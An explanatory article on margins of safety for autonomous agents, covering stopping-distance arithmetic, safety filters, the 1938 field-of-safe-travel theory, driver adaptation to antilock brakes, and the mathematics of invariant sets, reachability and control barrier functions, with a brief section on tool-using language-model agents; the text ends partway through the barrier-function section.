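# Margins of safety in the action spaces of autonomous agents

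## The basic ideas of safe actions, safe states and margins

An autonomous agent is a machine or program, such as a self-driving car, a warehouse robot or a program that books travel, that chooses its own actions to reach a goal. A margin of safety is the room the agent keeps between what it does and what would cause harm. Drivers keep such a margin when they leave more clear road ahead than the car needs to stop. In 1938, psychologists described the region in which a driver can move safely, and control engineers later defined similar regions exactly for cars, aircraft and robots. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to apply the idea to agents built on language models, which act by running code, editing files and sending messages.

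*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of methods for keeping robots from catastrophic failure, gives the general engineering vocabulary. A simple example with a car and a wall can explain most of the terms.

### A car and a wall

A car is heading straight for a wall 30 m away. Its brakes can slow it at up to 8 m/s², and it has no room to swerve. The *state* is the set of facts about the agent and its surroundings that determine what can happen next, here the distance *d* to the wall and the speed *v*. The *action space* is everything the car could do at that moment, from full braking to full throttle. The *failure set* contains the states that count as harm, here those in which the car has hit the wall.

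A car travelling at speed *v* with braking deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. If *a* is 8 m/s² and an obstacle is 30 m ahead, a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) needs 25 m and can stop with 5 m to spare. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), it needs 39 m. The car has not hit anything yet and all its parts work, but no action available to it can prevent the crash. Full braking would only reduce the impact speed to about 12 m/s.

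A system that has not failed may therefore already be unable to avoid failure. The *safe set*, or safety envelope, contains only the states from which some course of action avoids the failure set forever. For the car, these are the states where *d* is at least *v*²/(2*a*), a condition that *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) derives for the same kind of braking problem. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone flying toward an obstacle too fast to avoid it, which is unsafe well before it collides.

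*Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) uses the term "inevitable collision state" for a state from which every path the aircraft can fly ends in a collision. Hess and colleagues use a slightly broader term, "potential collision state", which also includes states where a collision becomes unavoidable only if a disturbance such as the wind is unfavorable.

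A *margin* measures how far the present state is from some edge, and it matters which edge. The margin to the wall is 30 m at both speeds, so it doesn't show that the higher speed is unsafe. The margin to the edge of the safe set, measured along the road, is 5 m at the lower speed and −9 m at the higher one.

| Distance to the wall | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Margin to the edge of the safe set |
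|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m/s | 25 m | 5 m |
| 26 m | 20 m/s | 25 m | 1 m |
| 30 m | 25 m/s | 39 m | −9 m |
| 60 m | 25 m/s | 39 m | 21 m |

Whether an action is safe depends on the state in which the agent takes it. If the car holds its speed of 20 m/s for another tenth of a second, it travels 2 m. If the wall is 30 m away, the margin shrinks from 5 m to 3 m and the car can still stop in time. If the wall is 26 m away, the car has 24 m of road left but needs 25 m to stop. The *permitted actions* are the part of the action space that a rule or safety mechanism allows in the present state. Hsu and colleagues define them, for an ideal mechanism, as the actions that keep the next state inside the largest possible safe set whatever disturbances occur. When the car is 30 m from the wall and moving at 25 m/s, there are no such actions. Braking is still the best action, but only because it makes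 the crash slower.

### Staying inside the safe set

Under full braking, every metre the car travels also takes a metre off the distance it needs to stop, so a 5 m margin stays at 5 m until the car is at rest. This is an example of *invariance*. A set of states is invariant if an agent that starts inside it stays inside it. Mathematicians have studied the general conditions for invariance since the 1940s. In practice, invariance means the car does not have to look ahead through every possible future. If each step ends in a state where the car can still brake in time, the next step also starts in such a state.

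Full braking is the car's *recovery action*, the manoeuvre that returns it to a state known to be safe, here a standstill short of the wall. A *safety filter* checks each action the agent proposes and substitutes the recovery action for any that would leave the safe set. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) divides a filter into a monitor that evaluates the proposed action, a fallback policy that supplies the recovery, and a scheme for combining the two.

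Hess and colleagues simulate the simplest case, a controller that never brakes. The vehicle starts 8 m from an obstacle at 6 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 3.6 m to stop. The filter does nothing for the first 4.4 m and then brakes as hard as it can. A gentler design starts braking earlier and avoids the jolt. Both designs stop the vehicle in time, even though its controller is useless. Filters are appealing largely because an engineer can prove something about the filter and the brakes without understanding the controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can analyse.

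A robot can stay in a safe set by never moving, but Hsu and colleagues note that this may not satisfy some customers. They also recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they could not find a safe enough gap in highway traffic. Engineers therefore look for the largest safe set they can justify, so that the filter interferes as little as possible.

The safety claims that a margin can justify depend on the *operating domain*, the conditions under which those claims are meant to hold. The braking figure of 8 m/s² applies to the car's tyres on dry asphalt. If rain halves it, the car at 20 m/s needs 50 m to stop and no longer has the 5 m margin.

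Borquez and Fisac tested the value of a margin in such a case on a simulated racing car with a learned driving policy. They built the safety filter for one level of grip, then cut the friction from 1.05 to 0.6 without updating the filter. Without a filter, the car crashed in 45 of 60 laps on the good surface and in all 60 on the slippery one. A permissive filter, which lets the car approach the edge of the safe set quickly, prevented every crash on the good surface but allowed 10 on the slippery one. A cautious filter prevented every crash on both surfaces, but added about a second per lap where grip was good. The extra caution therefore improved safety only outside the operating domain, where no theorem guaranteed that it would. The car would presumably still crash with the cautious filter if the track were slippery enough.

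### Three ways to represent safe action

Designers can define safety by listing permitted actions, by specifying a set of safe states and measuring the distance to the set's edge, or by assigning penalties to risky actions. These methods differ most in how much a designer must know about the world beforehand.

The simplest safety mechanism uses a list of actions that someone has sorted into allowed and forbidden, and it only has to recognise which kind an action is. A speed limit works this way, and like any list that ignores the state, it can misjudge actions. A limit of 20 m/s allows a fatal approach when a wall is 20 m away and forbids a harmless approach at 25 m/s when the wall is 60 m away.

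Lists of permitted actions improve when they depend on the state, but then the designer has to decide which facts about the state matter. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) reduces a software agent's situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has permission to write and whether it is inside a protected directory. Each combination of facts has its own list of permitted actions, which always includes halting and handing over to a human.

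Baheri and Wei use logs of past runs to calculate an upper bound on the probability of irreversible harm within a fixed number of steps. In a file-system sandbox, seven different controllers behind such a filter produced no unsafe outcome in 1,050 episodes. The calculation depends on two strong assumptions. The chosen facts must capture everything in the history that is relevant to what happens next, and the designer must know every result that an action could have, though not how likely each one is. Baheri and Wei can quantify the effect of small departures from the first assumption, but the guarantee fails if the designer overlooks a single possible result, though in a sandbox an engineer can hope to identify them all.

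Defining safety by a set of states with a distance to its edge requires much more information, but it is also more useful. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes the safe set by a function *h* of the state, which is positive inside the set, zero on the edge and negative outside. For the car, *h* is *d* − *v*²/(2*a*). Given *h* and a model of how the system moves, one can work out the permitted actions in any state, including states that nobody considered in advance, and find the smallest correction that makes a proposed action safe. The designer needs the failure set, the *dynamics* (the rule by which a state and an action lead to the next state), the limits of the brakes, a bound on disturbances, and sensors that measure the state accurately. Hess and colleagues acknowledge that the full guarantee requires complete knowledge of all this, and that real systems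 only approximate it.

Costs come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes the most popular version, in which every action in every state has a cost between 0 and 1, and the agent seeks the highest reward it can get while keeping its expected total cost within a set limit. A similar version subtracts a weighted cost from the reward. The designer does not have to supply the dynamics, because the agent can learn the effects of its actions from experience. However, the designer does have to assign costs that correctly reflect the harm, and the agent may have to cause some harm to learn.

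The budget also applies only to the average cost. If a crash costs 1 and the budget is 0.01 per trip, an agent that crashes on one trip in a hundred is within its budget. A weighted penalty has a similar flaw, since a large enough reward for arriving early makes the risk worth taking. Wachi and colleagues list stricter versions, in which the cost must stay below a limit at every step with certainty, and relate them to the barrier functions of control theory. Ames and colleagues note that the word "barrier" came from optimisation, where people added such functions to a cost to keep solutions out of undesirable regions. So there is no sharp boundary between costs and safe sets, but a stricter cost constraint requires more of the kind of knowledge that a safe set needs.

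### Agents that act through software

A *language-model agent* is a language model that calls software tools in a loop, using the result of each call to choose the next. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 such calls by agents running on the company's models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls. Anthropic's own model, Claude, rated each call in isolation, so the ratings may miss actions that are unsafe only in context, just as holding one's speed for a tenth of a second looks harmless in isolation.

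A filter can catch a chatbot's harmful sentence after the model has written it and before anyone reads it, but *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) points out that no filter can reverse a sent email or an executed payment. Irreversible actions like these have to be checked before the agent takes them, as with the car.

The terms used for the car apply most easily to money. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) describes a shopping agent that must never let its user's bank balance fall below the monthly cost of living. The failure set is every balance below that cost, and the margin to failure is the balance minus that cost. Like the doomed car, an account can be outside the failure set but unable to avoid entering it. Suppose the cost of living is $2,000, the balance is $2,400, and the agent has just signed a contract that will take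 $600 on Friday, with no way to cancel and no income before then. The account still has a margin of $400, but it will inevitably fall to $1,800 on Friday.

Margins are harder to define for agents that work with files and messages. There is no unit for measuring how close an email is to a breach of confidence. Baheri and Wei observe that standard safety filters also start from a dynamical model, which these agents lack. The effect of a message depends on who reads it and what they do next. The state is hard to define too. Baheri and Wei note that a language model's natural state is the whole transcript of its work so far, which grows without limit. Even the transcript may omit facts that matter, such as whether a backup exists or whether a colleague has since edited the file.

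Waghmare and Sufi (2026) stress in *Can You Undo It?* that permission to use a tool does not mean anyone can undo a mistake made with it. They say exact restoration is possible only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent itself has authority to write that state back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Restoring a saved copy of a file, for example, can erase work that someone else has done since the copy was saved.

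Stopping may not be safe. Baheri and Wei assume that it always is, which is reasonable for an agent that tidies a directory. Pandya and colleagues give the counterexample of an agent that causes an accident by refusing to steer a fast car as it nears an obstacle. An agent that stops halfway through a transfer between two databases could leave both unusable.

Hess and colleagues call an environment open when it contains situations that nobody anticipated and specifying it completely in advance is impractical. Road traffic is one of their examples, but a car's stopping distance still follows from its speed and its brakes, whatever the obstacle. An agent that works through software also faces an open environment, but it has no such formula. It is unclear whether anyone can specify a safe region for it in advance and, if so, what would replace the distance to the wall and the power of the brakes.

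## The driver's field of safe travel, from 1938

In *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving*, Gibson and Crooks (1938) tried to explain what drivers attend to on the road and how it guides their steering and braking. James Gibson was an experimental psychologist who later became known for his theory of perception, and Crooks was a practical student of driving. The paper grew out of their conversations. It contains drawings of traffic situations but no experiments, and researchers have spent decades finding out which parts are true.

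### The field and the stopping zone

Gibson and Crooks called the region ahead of a driver the *field of safe travel* and defined it as "the field of possible paths which the car may take unimpeded". On an empty road, the field is a tongue of open surface between the road's two edges. *Formalizing Affordances in Situation Theory* (Lenarcic, 2011) summarises how Gibson and Crooks thought drivers use it. Things the car could hit have a negative *valence*, meaning the driver recoils from the thought of getting closer to them. The open road has a positive valence, which is strongest along the middle. Drivers steer by a series of small reactions that keep the car pointed into the middle of the field.

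Kerbs, parked cars, fog, darkness and the crest of a hill all limit the field. So does speed, because a fast car can't follow a sharp bend. A moving obstacle cuts the field off where it would meet the car, which may be far from where it is now. If a truck 100 m away is approaching at the car's own speed, the two will meet after each has travelled 50 m, and the field ends there. Drivers also have to keep clear of places that could hide something, such as blind corners, which a beginner may not recognise as dangerous.

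Around each obstacle, Gibson and Crooks drew *lines of clearance* to show how the driver's reluctance grows as the car gets closer. Shavit (2026), in *Reversible Dynamics, Asymmetric Actions*, points out that these lines represent degrees of reluctance rather than distances, so they don't show how many metres a driver will leave.

Gibson and Crooks held that the field is an objective fact about where the car can safely go, even if the driver does not perceive it. A driver adjusting the radio may perceive an open road when a stopped car is ahead. On this view, driving skill depends largely on how well the perceived field matches what the car can really do. The objective field resembles an engineer's safe set, which depends on the road and the brakes, not on how anyone perceives them.

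However, Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Which parts of the road guide obstacle avoidance?*, note that the 1938 paper also describes the field as part of the driver's subjective experience. Some of its boundaries only make sense that way. For example, Gibson and Crooks count legal taboos among the limits of the field, since a driver may avoid a harmless speed for fear of prosecution. An engineer would put a collision with the stopped car in the failure set and treat the speed limit as a rule about permitted actions.

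The *minimum stopping zone* is the stretch of road the driver needs to stop. It depends on the speed, the brakes and the road surface, so it corresponds to the stopping distance of the car approaching a wall. But Gibson and Crooks meant the zone as the driver senses it, and the driver can be wrong. In their account, drivers speed up because they want to arrive, and they slow down when the field contracts. They judge their speed mainly by the size of the zone and less by miles per hour. Driving starts to feel dangerous when the zone reaches almost as far as the field.

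Gibson and Crooks predicted that each driver tends to keep a habitual ratio of field depth to zone depth in given traffic conditions. This *field-zone ratio* is an index of caution and may fall when the driver is in a hurry. A car that is 30 m from a wall and needs 25 m to stop has a ratio of 30/25, or 1.2. At a ratio of 1, it would be exactly on the edge of the safe set.

The ratio is therefore a margin to the edge of the safe set, measured as a proportion instead of in metres. At a ratio of 1.2, a car at any speed can lose a sixth of its braking force and still stop in time. A fixed margin of 5 m protects a fast car against a much smaller loss than it does a slow car. Real drivers need a ratio well above 1.2, because the 25 m doesn't include the distance they travel while reacting. A driver who takes one second to react at 20 m/s covers 20 m before braking, so the ratio has to be at least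 1.8.

The field can also change shape suddenly. If a couch falls off the truck ahead, it blocks the road in front, and a new field may open elsewhere. The ditch the driver was just avoiding may become the only place with a positive valence.

### Better brakes and faster driving

In a footnote, Gibson and Crooks argued that more efficient brakes would not in themselves make driving safer. The stopping zone would shrink, but the driver would soon learn the new zone and allow "only the same relative margin" as before.

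Suppose new brakes raise the car's deceleration from 8 to 10 m/s². At 20 m/s, the zone shrinks from 25 m to 20 m, and the ratio rises from 1.2 to 1.5. The driver can return the ratio to 1.2 by speeding up to √(2 × 10 × 25), or about 22.4 m/s, which makes the zone 25 m again. The driver then travels 12% faster with the same 5 m to spare.

This driver is slightly worse off than before. At the higher speed, the car covers the spare 5 m in 0.22 seconds instead of 0.25, so the driver has less time to react. If the car hits something before the driver brakes, it also does so with 25% more kinetic energy.

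Researchers could test the prediction when antilock brakes became common in the 1980s and 1990s. These brakes rapidly release and reapply so that the wheels don't lock. The driver can still steer during an emergency stop, and the car usually stops in a shorter distance on a wet road. *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that a German engineer expected 10 to 15% fewer serious accidents if every car in Germany had antilock brakes.

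*Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes the best-designed test, in which researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes. Random assignment matters because cautious drivers might otherwise choose the safer cars. The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving behaviour in 1985 and 1986. The two groups crashed at about the same rate but had different types of crashes. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated for the better brakes, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

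Issues in Science and Technology describes two other studies with similar results. In one, observers of 213 taxis on the way to an airport found that those with antilock brakes followed the vehicle in front significantly more closely. They didn't drive faster, but dense traffic may have prevented it. In the other, the Highway Loss Data Institute, an American insurance research body, compared 1991 car models without antilock brakes with the 1992 versions that had them. Owners made about 8 claims per 100 vehicles for both, and the average claim was $2,215 for the older cars and $2,293 for the newer ones.

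Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, a study for the US road safety agency, concluded the opposite, that drivers do not adapt to antilock brakes in everyday driving. They measured the speeds of passing cars on Ohio highways with a laser gun and filmed the licence plates to look up which cars had antilock brakes. The type of brakes had no significant effect on speed at any site, on wet or dry roads, or for any model year. Cars with antilock brakes were slightly faster on average at every site, but the differences could have been due to chance.

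This conclusion goes beyond their data, because they only measured speed. A driver can also return to the old ratio by following more closely, since the car in front is one of the boundaries of the field. The airport taxis did this without going any faster.

Ordinary drivers may also never learn the new stopping zone, though the footnote assumes they do. In a national telephone survey for the same research programme, many drivers did not know what antilock brakes did or whether their car had them. The brakes behave differently only in hard stops, which most people rarely make. By contrast, after experimenters on a closed course explained the benefits and let drivers practise, those drivers went faster and braked later than a control group with conventional brakes. Taxi drivers, who spend all day on the road, probably resemble the practised group more than the average motorist does.

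Crash statistics don't settle the dispute. Mazzae and colleagues cite an early analysis in which cars with antilock brakes had 24% fewer fatal multi-vehicle crashes on wet roads, but 28% more fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road. Speeding could explain the increase, but so could steering too sharply in an emergency, because antilock brakes let drivers steer while braking hard. By 2000, the agency's analysts were finding benefits in most types of crash, including cars running off the road. If drivers always restored the old ratio, it is hard to see why these benefits would have appeared later.

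The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the one in the footnote. Some drivers offset part of a safety improvement, most plausibly when they notice it and have something to gain by driving faster or following more closely.

### What drivers monitor

To keep a constant field-zone ratio, a driver would have to compare the road ahead with a stopping distance that is not marked on it. In 1976, the psychologist David Lee proposed that drivers use a quantity they can see more directly, the *time to collision*, which is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. For the car 30 m from a wall at 20 m/s, it is 1.5 seconds.

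Drivers can estimate the time to collision without knowing the distance or the speed. As a car approaches an object, the object's image in the driver's eye expands. The size of the image divided by its rate of growth gives the time to collision. For example, a stationary vehicle 1.8 m wide and 30 m away covers an angle of about 0.06 radians. If the driver is approaching it at 20 m/s, that angle is growing at 0.04 radians per second, and 0.06/0.04 is 1.5 seconds. Kolekar and colleagues credit Lee with showing that time to collision predicts how people brake for both stationary and moving obstacles.

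Time to collision alone does not show whether a car is in the safe set. A car 10 m from a wall at 5 m/s and a car 80 m from it at 40 m/s are both two seconds from impact. If both can brake at 8 m/s², the slow car needs 1.6 m to stop and the fast one needs 100 m.

Lee answered that drivers can watch how quickly the time to collision changes while they brake. If a car at distance *d* and speed *v* brakes at a constant rate *a*, its time to collision changes at a rate of *ad*/*v*² − 1. The car stops in time if *d* is at least *v*²/(2*a*), or equivalently, if this rate is at least −½. A driver who sees the time to collision fall by more than half a second per second therefore has to brake harder. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² with the wall 30 m away, the rate is −0.4 at 20 m/s, and the car stops in time. At 25 m/s, the rate is −0.62, and the car crashes.

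This rule lets a driver tell from the changing image alone whether the current braking is enough. It doesn't show whether the car can still brake harder, so the driver also has to know how strong the brakes are. Shavit cites a 2005 experiment in which the psychologist Brett Fajen found that people adjust their braking to the maximum deceleration available. This supports at least part of the footnote on better brakes, since it means people can learn something like a stopping zone.

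Janssen and Thomas tested some of these quantities as warnings in a 1997 simulator experiment, which Issues in Science and Technology also describes. One system made the accelerator pedal harder to press when the time to collision fell below four seconds. Drivers using it spent less time within one second of the vehicle ahead and did not drive faster. When the experimenters added a second warning, for following less than one second behind, drivers followed more closely and drove faster than with the first warning alone.

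Another system projected the car's braking distance onto the windscreen as a red line, which in effect showed drivers their stopping zone. In simulated fog, drivers with the line spent more time close behind the vehicle ahead than drivers with no warning system. Seeing the zone accurately apparently encouraged them to use up the spare distance beyond it.

Researchers also disagreed about whether drivers think about risk. The Munich researchers were testing the psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory of *risk homeostasis*, which holds that people accept a certain level of risk and become less careful when a safety device takes them below it. The Finnish psychologists Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala argued in their 1976 book *Road-User Behaviour and Traffic Accidents* that drivers feel no risk at all most of the time. In their view, drivers learn from experience how much room feels comfortable,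 keep that room out of habit, and feel fear only when something cuts into it.

The two accounts make different predictions about better brakes. If drivers aim for a certain level of risk, they should offset any improvement that makes them feel safer by driving less cautiously. If they keep margins out of habit, an improvement that leaves the usual gaps looking the same may not change their driving until they are in a hurry or discover that they can stop in less room. The second account better fits the difference between hurried taxi drivers and ordinary Ohio motorists, although neither study was designed to compare the two accounts.

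In 1997, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen extended the idea of a safe field from drivers to whole organisations. *Risk management in a dynamic society* describes work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first the organisation goes bankrupt, beyond the second the workload becomes unacceptable, and beyond the third accidents happen. Managers push people away from the first boundary by demanding efficiency, and people move away from the second by looking for easier ways to work. Both pressures tend to push the work toward the boundary where accidents happen.

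Each step in this drift is usually a sensible shortcut that does no harm at first. The boundary may also be invisible, because well-protected systems have several layers of defence and breaching one often has no immediate effect. The same pressures may therefore use up a larger margin too.

Rasmussen recommended making the boundary visible and teaching people to recover near it. But making it visible can reduce the safety margin. Drivers who could see their braking distance as a red line in the fog drove closer to the vehicle in front. A visible boundary helps people who want to stay away from it, but it also lets people under pressure see how close to it they can get.

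### Measuring the field

Kolekar and colleagues wrote that Gibson and Crooks's field had been highly influential but had little experimental support. They measured something simpler, called the *driver's risk field*, by placing obstacles in front of drivers in a simulator and recording how much the drivers steered.

Eight people each drove a simulated car 1.8 m wide along a straight, empty road 7 m wide. The simulator held the speed at 25 m/s, so the drivers could only steer. Obstacles appeared at 77 positions in random order, between 25 m and 175 m ahead and up to about 2 m to either side. Each driver met every position four times, for a total of 308 trials per driver. As soon as an obstacle appeared, the driver called out a number for how much steering seemed necessary at that moment. The experimenters also recorded the largest steering angle in the following second.

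In 70 of the 77 positions, the car would have missed the obstacle if the driver had gone straight, but the experimenters did not tell the drivers this. All eight steered in response to some obstacles that were not in the car's path, which means they were keeping a margin to failure at the side of the car. Steering decreased along a bell curve the farther the obstacle was to the side. It also decreased with distance ahead, following a power law that fitted the steering angles closely (R² = 0.98).

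Kolekar and colleagues had expected the risk field to widen with distance, because small errors in steering and perception grow as a driver looks further ahead. For most drivers, it was wide near the car, narrow in the middle and wide again further away. They suggest that obstacles appearing suddenly at close range startled the drivers into steering before working out where the obstacle was. If so, part of the shape comes from the experiment and would be different for an obstacle the driver had seen coming.

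The numbers the drivers called out correlated with their steering at 0.86 on average. This is good evidence that drivers both perceive a region of risk and act on it. However, one driver reported a need to steer at 30 of the 77 positions without making a noticeable correction within the second.

Kolekar and colleagues distinguish the risk field from the field of safe travel. The risk field describes how strongly a driver responds to an obstacle in each position. The field of safe travel consists of the paths that remain open, and calculating it would require the risk field, the car's speed and heading, and other facts. The experiment confirms that drivers respond to obstacles in a graded way, much as the lines of clearance imply. It could not test the field-zone ratio, because the drivers had no control over their speed. All the obstacles were also identical, so the results don't show whether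 people would leave more room for a pedestrian than for a plank.

In *Mathematical Models of Human Drivers Using Artificial Risk Fields*, Jensen, Luster and colleagues (2022) recorded people driving around obstacles in a simulator, then worked backward to calculate which risk field would make that driving most likely. They could use these fields to predict the distribution of a car's future paths up to 20 seconds ahead with high accuracy. But their model could not account for how drivers chose to speed up or slow down in response to the road.

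Researchers have measured the steering part of the theory more successfully than the speed part. Gibson and Crooks explained speed by the relation between field and zone, which is still mostly qualitative. Kolekar and colleagues expect the risk field to keep its shape and grow with speed, since drivers tend to look a constant time ahead, but they left this for later experiments.

Shavit addresses a different gap in the 1938 theory, which describes a car moving forward along a road but does not cover reversing or reaching an exact position. A parking space can be big enough for the car and still be hard to get into. Shavit separates three clearances, each a margin to failure in metres. *Static fit* is the clearance around the car once it is parked. *Eventual access* is the clearance the car can keep all the way into the space if the driver may go back and forth as often as necessary. *Resource-bounded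 access* is the clearance it can keep with a limited number of changes between forward and reverse.

Shavit calculated these for one car entering one parking bay, either backwards or nose first. In both cases the car starts from the same position in the aisle and begins by moving forward.

| What the calculation allows | Clearance when backing in | Clearance when driving in nose first |
|---|---|---|
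| Parked car, ignoring how it got there | 0.50 m | 0.50 m |
| Unlimited changes of direction | 0.50 m | 0.50 m |
| Two changes of direction | at least 0.44 m | at least 0.28 m |
| One change of direction | at least 0.44 m | less than 0.18 m |

The two ways of parking are equally good if the driver can make any number of corrections. If corrections are limited, how much the two ways differ depends on where the car starts. A slow car can retrace any path in reverse, but reversing the path of a car that backed into a space means driving forward out of the space, which is a different task from driving in nose first.

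The result is also relevant to safe sets. Whether a state belongs to the safe set doesn't depend on how many steps it takes to avoid failure or how difficult they are. So two states can both belong to it even though one leaves far less room for an agent that can make only a few corrections. Shavit proposes experiments to find out whether people can perceive this difference when they look at a parking space or just remember the advice to back in.

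## Safe sets and control barrier functions, 1942 to 2019

Gibson and Crooks drew the field of safe travel, but they had no way to calculate whether a car would stay inside it. In 1942, the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo published a theorem that makes this kind of calculation possible for any system whose motion follows a known equation. Engineers later extended it to systems with a driver, and by 2014 they had a rule that a computer can apply to each action just before the agent takes it.

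### Nagumo's condition

Suppose a system's present state *x* completely determines its rate of change *x*′, written *x*′ = *f*(*x*). Nagumo (1942) showed that the system can stay inside a set if it moves inward or along the edge at every edge point. This avoids having to follow the system's path from each of infinitely many starting points.

When a function *h* describes the set, as *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*) does for the car approaching a wall, the condition fits on one line:

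*h*′ ≥ 0 wherever *h* = 0

Here *h*′ is the rate at which *h* changes as the system moves. Ames and colleagues add in their 2019 overview that the slope of *h* must not be zero at the edge. For example, *h* = *x*³ is positive for positive *x* and zero at zero. A point moving left at a constant speed crosses zero and leaves the set, but the test does not detect the crossing because *h* is flat at zero, which makes *h*′ zero at that instant.

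Some sets have corners, where no single smooth *h* describes the edge. *Nagumo Theorem For Constrained Differential Inclusions* (Reynaud, Maghenem and colleagues, 2025) gives the version of Nagumo's theorem that covers them. At each edge point, the velocity must lie in the *contingent cone*, which is roughly the directions in which a very short step stays in the set. At the corner of a square, the cone is the quarter of the plane between the two sides.

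Nagumo's theorem guarantees only that at least one path stays inside the set. *Local Invariance via Comparison Functions* (Cârjă, Necula and Vrabie, 2004) gives an example in which another path leaves. The set is everything on or below a horizontal line, and every point moves right at speed 1. Points above the line also rise at a rate of 3*y*^(2/3), where *y* is their height above it. A point that starts on the line can stay on it forever or rise at once, reaching height *t*³ after time *t*, because both paths satisfy the same equation. The set is therefore not invariant, even though Nagumo's condition holds everywhere on its edge.

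Engineers exclude such cases by assuming that *f* is *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning that the velocities at two nearby states differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the states. Then only one path leads from each state, and Nagumo's condition guarantees invariance.

Cârjă and colleagues name five mathematicians who rediscovered the theorem or a variant of it in the 1960s and 1970s. According to Ames and colleagues, researchers verifying computer-controlled machines seem to have rediscovered it in the 2000s.

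### Systems that can be steered

Nagumo's theorem describes a system with no control input, which has a single velocity *f*(*x*) in each state *x*. *Viability theory*, which the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began to develop in the 1970s, replaces *f*(*x*) with a set *F*(*x*) of all the velocities the system could have in that state. When a car drives toward a wall at speed *v*, its distance to the wall always shrinks at the rate *v*, but its speed can change at any rate the brakes and engine allow.

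The condition at the edge then depends on whether the agent controls the velocity. If it does, *F*(*x*) only has to contain at least one velocity in the contingent cone, and a set with this property is called *viable*. If the wind or another driver determines the velocity, every velocity in *F*(*x*) has to lie in the cone. Reynaud and colleagues cite Aubin's proof that, for suitably well-behaved systems, this stricter condition holds exactly when the set is invariant.

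For example, the set of states in which the car has not hit the wall is not viable, because it includes states where the car can no longer stop in time. Viability theorists therefore look for the *viability kernel*, the largest part of a set in which the agent can stay forever. For the car, the kernel is its safe set.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi value function

Viability theory defines the safe set of any system that one can model, but someone still has to calculate it. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain a method that starts from the failure set and works backward to every state from which failure may be unavoidable. Let *g*(*x*) be the distance from failure, which is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it. The *value function* is

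*V*(*x*) = max over actions, min over disturbances, min over future times *t*, of *g*(*x*(*t*))

*V* is the agent's smallest future distance from failure if it acts as well as possible and the disturbances are as bad as possible. The car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s does best by braking fully. It is closest to the wall when it stops, 5 m away, so *V* is 5 m. In general, *V* for this car is *d* − *v*²/(2*a*), the margin to the edge of the safe set.

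The calculation has to extend far enough into the future. At 25 m/s, the car still has 9 m of road left after one second of full braking, so a one-second calculation would classify it as safe, even though it hits the wall about 0.6 seconds later. The calculation also has to cover every moment up to the horizon, because checking only the final state would miss a collision such as a drone clipping a power line and flying on.

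Bansal and colleagues treat the problem as a game between the agent and the disturbance. If two aircraft must stay five miles apart, one can be the agent and the other the disturbance. The disturbance may react instantly to whatever the agent does. Wind does not react to an aircraft's controls, but a guarantee has to cover the worst possible wind for the controls the pilot has chosen.

One can find *V* by solving a differential equation backward from the end of the horizon, where *V* equals *g*:

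∂*V*/∂*t* + min{0, max over *a* of min over *b* of ∇*V* · *f*(*x*, *a*, *b*)} = 0

In this equation, *a* is the agent's action, *b* is the disturbance and ∇*V* is the slope of *V* in each state variable. The product ∇*V* · *f* is the rate at which *V* changes as the system moves. The agent picks the action that maximizes this rate against the worst disturbance. Because of the outer minimum with 0, looking further ahead can lower *V* but never raise it, so *V* reflects the worst moment. The solution gives the largest possible safe set and the best action at each state for staying in it.

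The difficulty is that standard solvers store *V* on a grid, and every extra state variable multiplies the size of the grid. With 100 points per variable, the car's distance and speed need 10,000 grid points. A drone with three position and three velocity coordinates needs 10¹² points, or about 4 terabytes at four bytes per point. A model with ten variables needs 10²⁰ points, or 400 million terabytes.

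Faster computers are of limited help. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs in real time on a robot's own graphics processor, but on a grid of this kind, a computer 100 times as powerful can handle only one more variable.

Bansal and colleagues describe several ways around the problem. Some models can be split into smaller parts that can be solved separately, and researchers have used this to calculate safe sets for drone models with six and ten variables. Another method treats some state variables as disturbances, which makes the safe set smaller than it needs to be, but the guarantee still holds. Neural networks can approximate *V* with much less memory, though it is harder to say what an approximation guarantees.

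### Control barrier functions

An engineer who cannot compute the largest safe set can propose a smaller one and check that the agent is able to stay in it. Suppose the engineer has a candidate *h* and wants to know which actions to permit. For the car, let *b* be the braking deceleration, which is negative when the car accelerates. The distance falls at the rate *v* and the speed falls at the rate *b*, so

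*h*′ = −*v* + *vb*/*a*

Nagumo's condition lets the driver give any command inside the safe set, but at the edge *h*′ must be at least zero, so the driver has to brake at the full rate *a*. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, point out that controllers built this way change their commands abruptly and may switch rapidly back and forth at the edge.

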